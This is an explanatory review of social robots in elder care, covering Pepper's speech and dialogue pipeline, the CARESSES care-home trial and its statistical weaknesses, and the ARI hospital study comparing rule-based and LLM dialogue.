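# Social robots for older adults in healthcare: safety, engagement and the limits of multimodal interaction

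## How a care robot hears, sees and answers, and how its effects are measured

A social robot is a physical machine built to interact with people through speech, gesture, touch or expression. Most look somewhat like a person or an animal, though some have a plain, object-like design, as Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues note in *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare* (2026). A socially assistive robot is a social robot meant to help its user through that interaction rather than through physical work. It might remind someone to take a pill, lead a seated exercise class, run a memory game or chat. The socially assistive robots that older people meet include Pepper and ARI, which are humanoids on wheels; PARO, a furry robotic seal; ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot; and Hyodol, a soft talking doll.

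Care services try these robots partly because they expect to run short of staff and partly because older people are lonely, though these needs are not evidence that the robots meet them. In Japan, people aged 65 or over make up 29.6% of the population, and one estimate puts the shortage of care workers at about 590,000 by fiscal 2040, according to 凤凰网's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026), a Chinese news report on a patient-lifting robot, which is a care robot but not a socially assistive one. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, report that care providers face too few staff, rising costs, and more people who want to grow old in familiar surroundings. A robot that only talks cannot take over a night shift, but it can fill some of the hours when nobody visits. Cohn, Lanzi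 and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, cite earlier research in which people with dementia felt that voice assistants helped them cope with loneliness.

### Pepper

SoftBank, the Japanese telecoms group, and its French subsidiary Aldebaran unveiled Pepper on 5 June 2014, at a base price of 198,000 yen. According to the launch specification (SoftBank, 2014), the humanoid robot is 121 cm tall and weighs 28 kg. It rolls at up to 3 km/h and can climb no more than 1.5 cm, so a raised door sill may stop it. The head holds four microphones, two colour cameras, a 3D sensor and three touch sensors, and each hand has a touch sensor. Sonar, lasers and bumpers in the base help it avoid collisions. Twenty motors move the body, and a 10.1-inch touchscreen sits on the chest. SoftBank's main claim was that Pepper could read emotions from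 faces and voices.

Pepper sold poorly. SoftBank stopped assembling it in August 2020 after unsold robots piled up, though a spokeswoman called this a suspension that the company might reverse (Hyuga and Alpeyev, *SoftBank shelves its robot Pepper, touted as the first machine with emotions*, 2021). But unnamed sources told Reuters that a restart would be costly, that SoftBank had made only 27,000 units, and that limited functions and unreliability had hurt sales (Nussey, *SoftBank shrinks robotics business, stops Pepper production*).

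Researchers kept using the robots they had. A Pepper in a 2026 study is therefore at least six years old, and its tablet runs Android 6, as Studerus, Zhong and Vonschallen point out in *A Framework for Low-Latency, LLM-driven Multimodal Interaction on the Pepper Robot* (2026). Official support has become uncertain since Aldebaran's liquidation in 2025. The main change since 2014 has been to the software that turns a spoken question into an answer.

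### One question, from microphone to gesture

Suppose a care-home resident asks the robot Pepper, "Where is the toilet?" A nurse would answer within a second and point. Pepper's software has to complete a series of steps, nearly all of which are harder with older users.

Some voice systems do nothing until they detect a wake word, such as "Alexa". The user has to remember this word, which can be hard for a person with dementia. Cohn and colleagues left two participants with dementia out of their analysis of recognition errors because they had so much trouble producing the right wake word. They suggest a physical or on-screen button as an alternative.

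A care robot's microphones pick up background noise along with speech, usually from television, radio and overlapping conversations, according to Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues. Beamforming, which combines several microphones to favour sound from one direction, helps somewhat. Quiet voices make the problem worse, and the speakers with dementia in Cohn and colleagues' study were quieter than their healthy peers. The robot Pepper also lacks echo cancellation, so it cannot subtract its own voice from what the microphones record. Studerus and colleagues therefore mute the microphone whenever Pepper talks. If a resident asks for the toilet while Pepper is still greeting her, it will not hear her unless she knows to tap the screen first.

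Next the software has to decide when she has finished speaking. The simplest rule is a silence timeout, which ends the turn after a set number of seconds without speech. A short timeout makes the robot interrupt people who pause mid-sentence, while a long one makes them wait for every reply. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) measures this trade-off for Turkish speech. Half of the pauses inside a turn lasted less than 0.50 seconds, but to interrupt no more than 10% of all such pauses, the system had to wait 1.38 seconds at the end of every turn. Because the 10% applies to each pause rather than each sentence, the robot would interrupt about 27% of sentences that contain three pauses, assuming the risk at each pause is independent.

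The software can also use the words to judge whether a speaker has finished. "Where is the", for example, is plainly incomplete. In the scheme tested on Turkish, the software waits a short time, then uses a model to score how complete the sentence seems. It answers if the score is high enough, and otherwise waits until a longer time limit. At the same 10% interruption rate, the best text-based scorer cut the delay by about a tenth of a second, a small but real gain. The speakers were not specifically older people.

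Voice assistants can mistake an older speaker's pause for the end of a turn, but the size of the problem is unclear. *Everything Counts* (2025) describes work by Addlesee and Eshghi in which short mid-sentence pauses by people with dementia often made the assistant start talking, which frustrated them. Cohn and colleagues recommend that assistants wait longer before they stop listening to people with dementia, who speak more slowly. In their own study, however, the speakers with dementia paused less than the healthy group. Participants were reading aloud commands that began with "Alexa", and the researchers suspect that the group with dementia left out the usual pause after the wake word. People reading aloud also don't have to search for words, which is when long pauses would be expected.

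Once the turn is over, speech recognition, the software that turns spoken words into text, produces a transcript. The standard measure of its quality is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate is (S + D + I) / N, where S is the number of words wrongly substituted, D the number left out, I the number wrongly inserted, and N the number of words the person said. If someone says "Where is the toilet" and the software writes "Where is the towel", it has made one error in four words, a rate of 0.25. "Where the toilet" also scores 0.25, although it keeps the meaning. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (2025), a test of recognition software on ten Dutch adults aged 65 and over, explains that the rate also depends on how the reference transcript treats capitals, punctuation and fillers such as "uh".

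Cohn and colleagues measured how dementia affects speech recognition. They had two versions of Whisper, a widely used recognition model, transcribe recordings of 83 older Americans reading commands to an Amazon voice assistant. The average error rate was about 0.12 for people with normal cognition, 0.14 for people with mild cognitive impairment, and 0.32 for people with dementia. In a four-word question, that is about half an error for people with normal cognition and one and a third for people with dementia. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and experience with voice assistants.

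These figures could overstate or understate the problem. The two Whisper versions were small enough to run on a laptop, and the larger one narrowed the gap for speakers with dementia, so a bigger model might well do better. But the participants read prepared sentences, which are easier to transcribe than spontaneous speech, and the study excluded people with severe impairment. Cohn and colleagues regard their result as a conservative estimate of the trouble in real use.

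The text then goes to the part that chooses a reply. In older robots this is a rule-based dialogue system. Its designers list in advance the things a user may want (intents), with typical phrasings and a reply for each. The software matches the incoming words to the nearest intent and computes a confidence score. If the score is above a threshold, the robot speaks the stored reply. Otherwise, it asks the user to repeat the question. Such a robot can answer "Where is the toilet?" if its designers included that question, but it will probably fail on "I need to go." A major advantage of this method is that a person wrote every sentence the robot can say and could check the directions beforehand.

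A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and generates replies without needing a list of intents. It receives standing instructions, the conversation so far and the new transcript, then produces a reply piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what precedes it. This handles "I need to go" far better than matching against a list of intents, and often a garbled transcript too. But its training text does not establish where the toilet is in this particular building, and an LLM without that information may still generate fluent directions to the wrong door.

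Designers can reduce the risk by putting the facts into the instructions or by limiting the model to approved sources. Qiu, Liu and Hao (2026), in *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care*, describe a robot for patients with osteoarthritis whose developers limited the model to approved hospital information. Another method is function calling, in which the model outputs the name of a function and its settings instead of ordinary text, and the robot's software runs the function and returns the result to the model. Studerus and colleagues gave their model functions for moving, directing Pepper's gaze, using the tablet and searching the web. They also gave it the locations on the robot's map, so it can look up a toilet that staff have marked instead of guessing where it is. Most care robots are less integrated than this. Qiu and colleagues found that developers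 usually add the LLM as a conversational layer and leave the older movement software largely unchanged, so a robot may talk much better than its predecessor without moving any better.

Finally, text-to-speech software reads the reply aloud. People with hearing loss may miss a correct answer, so Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ask for short prompts, clear speech and high-contrast captions on a screen. Pepper can also raise an arm towards the right door. The same researchers advise designers to use a small, fixed set of slow, exaggerated gestures, such as a point, a wave and an open-handed stop, because poor eyesight, glare and clutter make subtle gestures easy to miss.

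Every step in this chain adds to the latency, the delay between the end of the user's turn and the start of the robot's reply. On robots like Pepper, the total has often been several seconds. A speech-to-speech model shortens the chain by taking in audio and answering in audio, with no separate text step. This also lets it respond to tone of voice, which a transcript leaves out. However, developers have less control over the exact wording. Studerus and colleagues kept a transcription mode as an option because it can work better for some dialects, such as Swiss German, and because it supplies a confidence score that the model can use to identify doubtful transcripts. Their paper describes software and doesn't report a trial with users, so it can't show whether older people get on better with it.

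### What the camera and the touchscreen add

Multimodal interaction combines several channels, here speech, vision, touch and a screen. In the toilet example, the robot first uses its camera to detect that a person is standing in front of it and to locate her face, so that it can turn its head towards her. Studerus and colleagues run this person tracking on a computer inside Pepper's head. For more demanding visual tasks, their system takes a single picture when the model requests one and sends it to a model that accepts images as well as speech. If an obstacle blocks Pepper on the way to the toilet, the software takes a picture automatically, and the model can recognise that a walking frame is in the way. That picture goes to an outside company's servers, which raises a privacy concern in a building where people are sometimes half dressed.

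Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues list conditions that make care homes difficult for cameras: narrow corridors, strong changes in light, people half hidden behind furniture, and equipment that moves from day to day. To avoid false alarms, they propose that gesture recognition respond only after a person has held a steady pose for about one second. A person with a tremor may find that difficult.

The touchscreen's functions are simpler, but it is probably the more useful of the two when speech fails. It can show whether the robot is listening, print the answer in large letters, and offer an arrow or yes and no buttons. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues propose a fixed sequence in which the robot falls back on a screen prompt, tries again, and then refers the matter to a person. But someone with poor eyesight needs large targets and a spoken announcement when the microphone goes on or off,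 and someone with advanced dementia may not connect the picture on Pepper's chest screen with the question they have just asked.

### What the studies measure

Researchers assess a care robot's system performance, its users' engagement and their wellbeing, and a robot can do well on any one of these and badly on the others. System performance is how well the robot does its job, such as helping a resident find the toilet. Researchers measure it with error rates, delays, the share of requests the robot handles correctly and the time it takes to recover from a fault. Engagement, which includes whether the resident wanted to talk to the robot, is how actively a person takes part in an interaction. Researchers judge it from speech, movement and expression or from usage logs. Wellbeing includes whether the resident is less lonely, calmer or healthier a month later.

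Five questionnaires and tests recur in the trials, and they do not all run in the same direction.

| Scale | What it covers | Range | A higher score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) | Orientation, memory, attention, language, copying a figure | 0–30 | Better cognitive function |
| UCLA Loneliness Scale, short form (ULS-8) | Eight statements about feeling alone or left out | 8–32 | More loneliness |
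| SF-36 | 36 questions on physical and mental health, grouped in eight subscales | 0–100 per subscale | Better health |
| System Usability Scale (SUS) | Ten statements about how usable a system feels | 0–100 | Better usability |
| Acceptability E-Scale | Six questions on ease, usefulness and satisfaction | 6–30 | Greater acceptance |

The ULS-8 and the SF-36 measure the person. Lower scores mean less loneliness on the ULS-8 but worse health on the SF-36 subscales. The SUS and the Acceptability E-Scale measure the person's opinion of the robot, and someone may find a robot usable without becoming less lonely. SUS scores run from 0 to 100 but are not percentages. Users rate ten statements from 1 to 5, half of them worded favourably and half unfavourably. The scorer converts each answer to between 0 and 4 points, with 4 the most favourable, and multiplies the sum by 2.5. Studies use the MMSE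 mostly to describe their participants' cognitive ability, because a robot that suits people who score 28 may be useless to people who score 12.

The design of a study determines how much these numbers can prove. Many evaluations last a single session, in which a resident talks to the robot for perhaps half an hour and fills in a form. The result shows whether she could use the robot and liked it that day, while it was new. A before-and-after study of the same people or ward can detect a change but cannot easily identify its cause, since the staff, the season and the software may also have changed. Surveys can reach far more users at little cost, but the people who gave up on the robot are the least likely to reply. In their review of 39 studies in private homes, Karaosmanoglu and colleagues found that some surveys and mixed-method studies did not report how many people had failed to respond,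 and that some non-randomised studies had recruited only older adults who were already good with technology.

A randomised controlled trial assigns participants by chance, for instance to a robot or to usual care without a robot. If the groups are large enough, a difference between them at the end is probably due to the assignment. But a friendly researcher often sets up the robot and asks how things are going, and a trial against usual care cannot separate the effect of this attention from the effect of the robot. Blinding is another weak point. Participants will almost certainly notice whether they have a robot, but the person who scores the outcome need not know who had one. In four of the randomised trials that Karaosmanoglu and colleagues reviewed, it was unclear whether that person knew.

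In some experiments, a hidden operator listens from another room and chooses the robot's words or movements while the participant believes the robot is acting by itself. Researchers call this the Wizard of Oz method. It is a sensible way to find out whether people would want a robot with good conversational skills before anyone has built one. It does not test whether the software can do the job, and Qiu and colleagues found studies of LLM robots in which a hidden person still controlled some of the functions described as autonomous.

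Qiu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lima and colleagues compared a smart speaker, a face on a tablet and a physical robot in conversations designed for dementia care. Verbal engagement was above 94% with all three, but participants found the robot mentally harder to use because they had to call it by name before it would respond. Measuring engagement alone would have missed this difference, and neither result shows whether anyone felt less lonely afterwards.

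## Pepper in care homes: the CARESSES randomised trial

In 2019 researchers took Pepper into care homes in England and Japan to test whether a robot that adapts its conversation to residents' cultures would benefit them. The EU and the Japanese government funded the project, CARESSES (Culture-Aware Robots and Environmental Sensor Systems for Elderly Support). *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) compared three groups. Twelve residents had a Pepper with software tailored to their culture, eleven had a Pepper with a more generic version, and ten had usual care without a robot. No hidden operator chose the robot's words, so the trial tested the software itself, including its faults.

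### From 134 residents to 33

Staff at nine care homes, eight of them in England, nominated 134 residents. The researchers went through standard rating scales with the staff, and 111 residents passed. During recruitment, the researchers judged that another 12 were unlikely to qualify, mostly because of apparent memory problems. Of the remaining 99, 45 consented. Ten of those dropped out before testing began and two more left after one or two sessions with the generic robot, leaving 33, about a quarter of those nominated. Fourteen of the residents who declined said they were too tired, and only three objected to robots in care homes.

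The 33 participants had an average age of 82, and two thirds were women. Fifteen identified as English, fifteen as Indian and three as Japanese. *The CARESSES study protocol* (Papadopoulos, Hill and colleagues, 2020) had set a target of fifteen per group, but with so few Japanese participants, this is mostly a trial of English and Indian residents in England.

There is some doubt about whether residents were randomly assigned to groups. The trial paper and the protocol both describe random allocation, stratified by gender. However, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *CARESSES Testing and Evaluation Phases*, a copy of the public registry entry, lists the trial as non-randomised, with participants "purposefully allocated". It also describes the groups running in sequence, with usual care first, then the generic robot, then the tailored one. The entry may describe a plan that the team later dropped. If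 the team followed it, the groups could differ because of the season, or because the technicians had fixed more faults by the time the tailored robot arrived.

Residents and care staff did not know which version of the robot they had, but the researchers did. The health and loneliness questionnaires were conducted as one-to-one interviews, so a friendly researcher could have influenced the answers.

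### How the software chose a topic

CARESSES predates LLM dialogue in care robots. *Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Flow Management for Social Robots and Conversational Agents* (Grassi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa, 2021) describes software built around an ontology, a structured map of concepts and their relations. Experts on culture designed the map, which stores sentence fragments that the software combines during the conversation.

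The software picks a topic by looking for keywords in what the resident has just said. If she mentions football, it can talk about football. A remark like "I think so" is harder because it contains no topic, so the software has to decide whether to stay with the current topic, for example by asking about her favourite team, or move to another. If it chooses wrongly, its reply has nothing to do with what she said, which Grassi and colleagues regard as a common source of frustration.

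The robot's software models a user's preferences with a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities in which evidence about one item changes the estimates for others. In the protocol's example, the software may initially estimate that an American user likes baseball and not rugby. If he says the opposite, the software updates its estimates and the robot brings up rugby more often in later conversations.

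The tailored robot started with a knowledge base for the resident's own culture. With an English resident it might wave, then talk about football, Hollywood films or the Second World War. The generic robot started with a smaller, mixed knowledge base, so it might bow to the same resident and ask about sumo or Bollywood. Both versions began adapting to the individual in the second week, but only the tailored one applied what it learned to related topics. If an English resident liked sumo, the tailored robot also raised its estimate of how likely she was to enjoy other parts of Japanese culture.

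This makes the difference between the two robots fairly narrow. Both offered conversation, music, videos, games and calls to relatives, from the same body.

The developers preferred expert-written content because generative models can learn toxic or biased language. In *Sustainable Cloud Services for Verbal Interaction with Embodied Agents*, Grassi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa (2022) still considered such models unsuitable for robots that look after frail people. But even the later cloud version, with about 3,000 topics, is limited by its pre-written dialogue. We can therefore learn little from the 2019 results about how residents would get on with a robot that uses an LLM.

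### Two weeks with the robot

Each resident in the robot groups had six sessions in their own bedroom over two weeks, the first of them for training. A session could last up to three hours, so the 18 hours cited in accounts of the trial is a maximum. Under the protocol, 45 minutes counted as a full session, so a resident could complete all six in four and a half hours. Residents were also free to ignore the robot or leave the room.

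The table gives average scores from Papadopoulos and colleagues before the trial and after the two weeks. Higher scores are better on the three SF-36 subscales and worse on the ULS-8.

| Measure | Tailored robot (12 people) | Generic robot (11) | Usual care (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SF-36 emotional wellbeing | 83.0 → 89.3 | 74.2 → 74.9 | 82.8 → 67.6 |
| SF-36 role limitations (emotional) | 86.1 → 90.3 | 87.9 → 60.6 | 73.3 → 53.3 |
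| SF-36 social functioning | 83.3 → 74.0 | 77.3 → 79.6 | 86.3 → 76.3 |
| ULS-8 loneliness | 14.9 → 14.3 | 18.8 → 17.2 | 15.7 → 16.5 |

The main positive finding, shown in the first row, is that emotional wellbeing rose with the tailored robot and fell under usual care. The difference between these groups had a p-value of .019, meaning that if the robot made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 2% of the time.

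The tailored group gained 6.3 points and the usual-care group lost 15.2, a difference of 21.5 points. About 70% of that difference comes from the usual-care group getting worse. The gain with the robot was small and not statistically significant by itself. This subscale averages five questions, each with six possible answers, so moving one answer by one step changes the score by 4 points. A gain of 6.3 points means the average resident improved by about one and a half steps in total across the five questions.

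So the result depends heavily on why ten people without a robot felt worse after two weeks. The standard deviation of their scores rose from 12.7 to 30.0, which suggests that a few residents declined steeply while others changed little. Three people dropping 50 points each would lower the group's average by 15. Illness or bereavement could cause drops that large, and in a group of ten it would not take much bad luck. Papadopoulos and colleagues also raise the possibility that some residents were upset to see their neighbours get a robot when they did not, in which case the trial would partly have measured their disappointment.

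Another possibility is that the robot prevented a decline in residents, which is how Papadopoulos and colleagues interpret several of the results. The results for the generic robot only partly support this. Emotional wellbeing held steady in that group, but the score for emotional role limitations, which measures how far emotional problems interfere with daily activities, fell from 87.9 to 60.6 (p = .041). The subscale has three yes-or-no questions, so across eleven people the fall amounts to nine more answers out of 33 reporting a problem. The score fell by a similar amount, 20 points, in the usual care group, so it would be rash to conclude that the generic robot did harm.

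Social functioning got much less attention, although it is close to a companion robot's purpose. It fell by about 9 points with the tailored robot and 10 under usual care.

### Twelve tests and one small p-value

Papadopoulos and colleagues compared the tailored robot with usual care on twelve outcomes: eight SF-36 subscales, a question on change in health, two SF-36 totals and loneliness. They treated any p-value below .05 as significant and did not correct for the number of tests. Emotional wellbeing was the only outcome with a p-value below that threshold.

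The trouble with this is that each test is another chance of a false alarm. If a robot had no effect on anything, and the twelve tests were independent, the probability of at least one p-value below .05 would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The probability of at least one as low as .019 would be about 21%. A Bonferroni correction deals with the problem by dividing the threshold by the number of tests:

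.05 / 12 ≈ .004

The observed p of .019 is more than four times the Bonferroni threshold. Bonferroni is too strict when outcomes overlap, as they do here because the totals are built from the subscales, but a correction would have to be very mild for this result to remain significant. Pooling both robot groups and comparing them with usual care gave p = .031 for emotional wellbeing, but this is hardly independent confirmation because it reuses the same ten usual-care residents and twelve people with the tailored robot.

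A second statistical problem is that the spread of scores differed greatly between the groups. The final standard deviation was 7.7 with the tailored robot and 30.0 under usual care, but the p-value comes from an analysis of covariance, which adjusts the final scores for the starting scores and assumes about equal spread. Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal spread, gives a p-value of almost exactly .05 on the published final scores. This test does not adjust for starting scores, but that should not matter much because the two groups started at about the same level.

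These problems are more serious because the researchers had not named emotional wellbeing in advance as the trial's primary outcome. The registry entry, as copied by Syfrah (2018), lists residents' perception of the robot's cultural competence as the primary outcome, with the SF-36 and loneliness among the secondary outcomes. On the cultural competence measure, which runs from 0 to 28, the tailored robot scored 20.8 after one week and 22.4 after two, while the generic robot scored 19.5 and 21.3. Residents rated the tailored robot about a point higher both times, but the generic robot's score rose slightly more. Papadopoulos and colleagues nevertheless write that the tailored group showed the greater improvement overall.

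Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge most of the other weaknesses. They say that the trial was exploratory and lacked statistical power, and that they had only two robots and found on average four willing and eligible residents per home. They do not know whether any effect would last beyond two weeks. They planned an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone, including dropouts, in the group they were assigned to, but the published tables cover only the 33 who finished.

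### Loneliness

On a scale from 8 to 32, loneliness fell by 0.6 points with the tailored robot and 1.6 with the generic one, and rose by 0.8 under usual care. None of the comparisons with usual care was close to statistically significant (p = .28 for the tailored robot). The generic group started out the loneliest, so it had more room to improve.

Public accounts of the trial were more confident. In a 2020 University of Bedfordshire press release, *Culturally competent robots could improve mental health and loneliness in older people*, project leader Antonio Sgorbissa says the team had demonstrated that such robots "can relieve loneliness and improve mental health". A case study submitted to REF 2021, the UK's national assessment of university research, makes the stronger claim that the cultural software reduced loneliness compared with a robot that lacked it. In the trial, the average loneliness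 results were better for the robot without the software. Grassi and colleagues wrote in 2022 that more than 30 residents had talked with the system for 18 hours, but 23 residents completed the trial with a robot, for up to 18 hours each.

### A robot that stayed where it was

Pepper can drive around a room, but to keep residents safe, the researchers kept it in one place, within three feet of the resident unless she wanted it elsewhere. It only swivelled to face her. Battistuzzi, Papadopoulos and colleagues explain in *Socially Assistive Robots, Older Adults and Research Ethics* that a moving robot can be a hazard to people with poor sight, mobility or coordination. The trial therefore did not test whether Pepper can move safely around a frail person's bedroom.

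A researcher and a technician sat outside the bedroom during every session, watching and listening by live video and audio so they could step in if the robot failed or the resident seemed distressed. This was sensible for a trial, but it required up to 36 hours of staff time for 18 hours with a robot. Papadopoulos and colleagues say that being able to intervene when technical problems occurred was critical, but they don't report how often anyone had to. They also acknowledge that residents who knew they were being watched may have talked to the robot differently.

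The team did not have the robot give medication reminders because of ethical concerns. A missed or mistaken reminder can hurt someone. The researchers also told care staff not to rely on the robot and to carry on with their normal work.

Finally, the team prepared for residents who might miss the robot. Researchers stayed with anyone who was upset after the last session and telephoned every participant one week and three weeks later. If a resident was still sad, they would tell the resident's carer. Participants also got a photo album and videos of their time with Pepper. Battistuzzi and colleagues list attachment among the risks of such studies, because a resident who has bonded with a robot may suffer when it leaves at the end of the project.

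The trial tested a stationary robot with two people outside the door. It did not test the robots envisaged in CORDIS's *Culture Aware Robots and Environmental Sensor Systems for Elderly Support*, the project's report to the EU, which would stay with older people around the clock, ease loneliness and raise the alarm after a fall. Before leaving Pepper alone with residents, a care home would need to know how often the people outside the door had to go in, and what would have happened without them. Some later projects keep a person involved by design, such as the dementia-care system in *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026).

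### The residents left out

Papadopoulos and colleagues warn against applying their results to people with severe dementia or severe frailty, but the entry criteria were stricter than that warning suggests. Residents could join only if they scored 2 or less on a cognitive scale from 0 (intact) to 6 (very severe impairment), on which a 3 already indicates moderate to severe impairment. They also needed a score of zero on a scale of aggressive behaviour, a limited degree of frailty, a room of their own, and enough English or Japanese to hold a conversation.

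This makes sense because a person with severe dementia may be unable to give informed consent, or may forget having given it and be frightened to find a robot in the room. Battistuzzi and colleagues wrote ethics exercises for the project's roboticists, including one about an invented participant, Mrs Smith, whose mind declines during the trial until she no longer understands what the robot is for. The guidance is to withdraw a participant if the robot causes distress that nobody can remedy.

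But the exclusion leaves care homes without evidence on many of the people they look after. Residents with severe dementia are probably the least able to use a talking robot, since speech recognition already makes far more errors with people who have milder dementia. They are also less able to say they want it to stop. Advinia Health Care, which owned most of the English homes in the trial, is one of the UK's largest providers of dementia care. Its chairman said in the 2020 press release that the company was working to bring the robot into routine care of vulnerable people. The trial did not test whether that would be safe or useful for the company's residents with advanced dementia.

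Other studies of talking robots have also often focused on people with milder cognitive impairment. In *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, Respess, Blalock and Lobaton describe a newer Pepper pilot aimed at mild cognitive impairment, with 11 older adults and 9 family carers. Trials of PARO, a robotic seal, have included people with more severe impairment, including dementia, partly because using it doesn't require conversation.

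### What people in the homes said

The protocol included interviews with residents about how the robot had affected them, but the trial paper reports only the quantitative results. The most detailed published account from the homes seems to be *A qualitative exploration of care home workers’ views and training needs*, based on interviews with 23 staff at four of the English homes. One worker described a resident who looked forward to Pepper and remembered each day it was due. Another found the robot ugly and "quite frightening", and thought that a resident with dementia might too. A third worried that someone with dementia might wake at night next to a robot they had forgotten about. These accounts of residents' feelings are second-hand, and the concerns about dementia are speculative because the trial had screened out most residents with the condition.

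Irena Papadopoulos, who led the work on the cultural content, said in the press release that participating residents were mostly positive but criticised some of the interactions, probably because of speech recognition. *The CARESSES trial and results* (Papadopoulos, 2022) also reports findings on user satisfaction, attitudes to robots and the feasibility of the trial.

The telephone calls at one and three weeks were informal checks for distress and did not repeat the questionnaires. No larger trial in care homes appears to have followed. Grassi and colleagues moved the software to the cloud, then ran trials with 300 school pupils and with hospital patients who had spinal cord injuries. SoftBank had stopped assembling Pepper a month before Advinia's chairman announced the plan to use it in routine care.

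## A hospital robot before and after a language model: ARI in Paris

The CARESSES trial tested Pepper without an LLM, but a study at Broca Hospital in Paris tested the humanoid robot ARI both with and without one. In 2023, ten patients at the hospital's geriatric day unit talked to ARI while it ran a mostly rule-based dialogue system. Later that year, 18 other patients talked to ARI after its developers had rebuilt the system around an LLM. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot* (Blavette, Dacunha et al., 2025) reports that successful exchanges rose from 25% to 74.5% of the total. The patients' engagement, which the researchers rated from video, did not change significantly.

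### A side room at the day unit

Patients come to the unit for consultations on memory, cancer, heart disease and other conditions, and many spend much of the day waiting. The robot in the EU-funded SPRING project was meant to greet them, give directions, explain what happens at a consultation and help them pass the time with jokes and quizzes. ARI, made by the Spanish company PAL Robotics, is 1.65 m tall and weighs 50 kg. It has wheels, arms that can gesture but not carry things, and a touchscreen on its torso that displays a transcript of the conversation.

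The tests were easier than that job would be. According to *Socially Pertinent Robots in Gerontological Healthcare* (Alameda-Pineda, Addlesee and colleagues, 2024), the ethics approval kept ARI out of the main waiting room so that patients who didn't want to talk to it would not feel unwelcome. Volunteers met it in a side room of less than 20 square metres, where there was little noise and the robot had almost no room to move around. Some still refused once they saw it, partly because of its size.

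Patients often bring a relative, but the original software replied to everything anyone said, so it interrupted people who were talking to each other (Addlesee, Cherakara and colleagues, 2024, *Multi-party Multimodal Conversations Between Patients, Their Companions, and a Social Robot*). The developers designed the new system to handle two people at once, and the European Commission quotes the project's coordinator calling it the first that can. But according to the project's final report to the EU, CORDIS's *Socially Pertinent Robots in Gerontological Healthcare*, the hospital tests gave priority to single users, and the team evaluated group interaction in controlled settings.

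A researcher stayed in the room throughout each session. Patients first heard a rough description of what the robot could do, then asked it whatever they liked.

### What the developers changed

In the first wave of tests, from May to July 2023, ARI's software mostly matched questions to a list of intents and retrieved stored answers. For the second wave, from September to December, the developers switched to Vicuna-13B, an openly available LLM with 13 billion parameters. They wrote instructions for it in French, gave it information about the hospital, and told it not to offer medical advice.

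Addlesee and colleagues got better results from GPT-4 than from Vicuna, but they did not want to send patients' conversations to an outside company and lacked the hardware for a larger open model. Blavette and colleagues describe Vicuna as locally hosted, which is only loosely true. According to Alameda-Pineda and colleagues, a computer on the premises processed the sound and images, while the text of the conversation went over a 4G connection to a project partner's server. This kept the data within the project, but ARI could not hold a conversation if the connection failed.

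### Four kinds of error

The researchers filmed the sessions and divided the video into 130 exchanges. An exchange began when the patient spoke and ended when the robot replied or failed to reply. The shortest lasted 7 seconds and the longest just over three minutes. Two researchers checked each exchange for four kinds of error, which could occur in any combination, and judged whether the exchange had succeeded.

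| Result | What it means | Rule-based version (36 exchanges) | LLM version (94 exchanges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension failure | Silence, or "I don't understand" | 47.2% | 17.0% |
| Inappropriate reply | Asked when an appointment is, the robot gives the hospital's opening hours | 36.1% | 14.9% |
| Incomplete reply | "The toilets are on your left as you come out of ..." | 0% | 14.9% |
| Technical error | The speech fails, the sound drops out or the screen freezes | 11.1% | 11.7% |
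| No error | None of the above | 27.8% | 70.2% |
| Success | A relevant and coherent answer to the request | 25.0% | 74.5% |

With the rule-based version, nearly half the exchanges contained a comprehension failure, and many contained several. Patients repeated themselves without success. The average fell from two failures per exchange to 0.6 with the LLM.

Only the LLM version gave incomplete replies, probably because the rule-based version's stored answers were already whole sentences. Blavette and colleagues don't establish why the replies were cut off, but a length limit or a lost connection could explain it. Incomplete directions may be worse than none if the patient sets off anyway.

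Only 28 of the LLM version's 94 exchanges contained an error, but those 28 averaged about two kinds of error each.

One weakness of this definition of success is that a relevant and coherent answer can be false. Addlesee and colleagues give an example from their LLM system. When a user said "We are hungry", the robot gave directions to the café but added that they should fast before their visit. The model's instructions didn't mention fasting. A coder might well have spotted this error, but the study doesn't describe systematically checking the answers against the facts. The 74.5% is therefore best read as the share of exchanges that went smoothly, which is probably somewhat higher than the share in which the patient learned something true.

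### Was it the language model?

Blavette and colleagues write that the improvement coincided with the LLM and that other factors may have contributed. There are several such factors, some more important than others.

The researchers analysed the 130 exchanges as if they were independent, although they came from only 28 people. Someone with a faint voice may account for five failures in a row, and these are not five separate pieces of evidence. The reported p-value for the rise in success, below .001, is therefore too small. But the rise is large. Even if we count each patient as a single observation, which is a much stricter test, a rough calculation gives a p-value of about .01.

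Each version also had a different group of users. The groups were similar in age and education, but the group that used the LLM had a lower average MMSE score (25.3 against 28.0), which if anything should have made the LLM version's task harder. I'm more concerned that the groups may have asked different things, since nobody gave them a script. An LLM can quite easily give a relevant and coherent reply to small talk, so a group that chatted more would raise the success rate.

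The researchers recruited 41 patients but analysed only 28. They excluded the other 13 because the patient refused to engage, the equipment malfunctioned, or there was no consent to film or no usable video. The paper doesn't give the number excluded for each reason. Because some malfunctions were left out, the technical error rate of about 11% may be too low. A companion study at the same unit lists 11 patients in the first wave and 30 in the second, which also makes 41. If these are the same people, 12 of the 13 exclusions came from the LLM group, and the error rate may be especially understated for that version. But even if each of those 12 patients had five exchanges and every one failed, the LLM version's success rate would fall to about 45%, which is still well above 25%.

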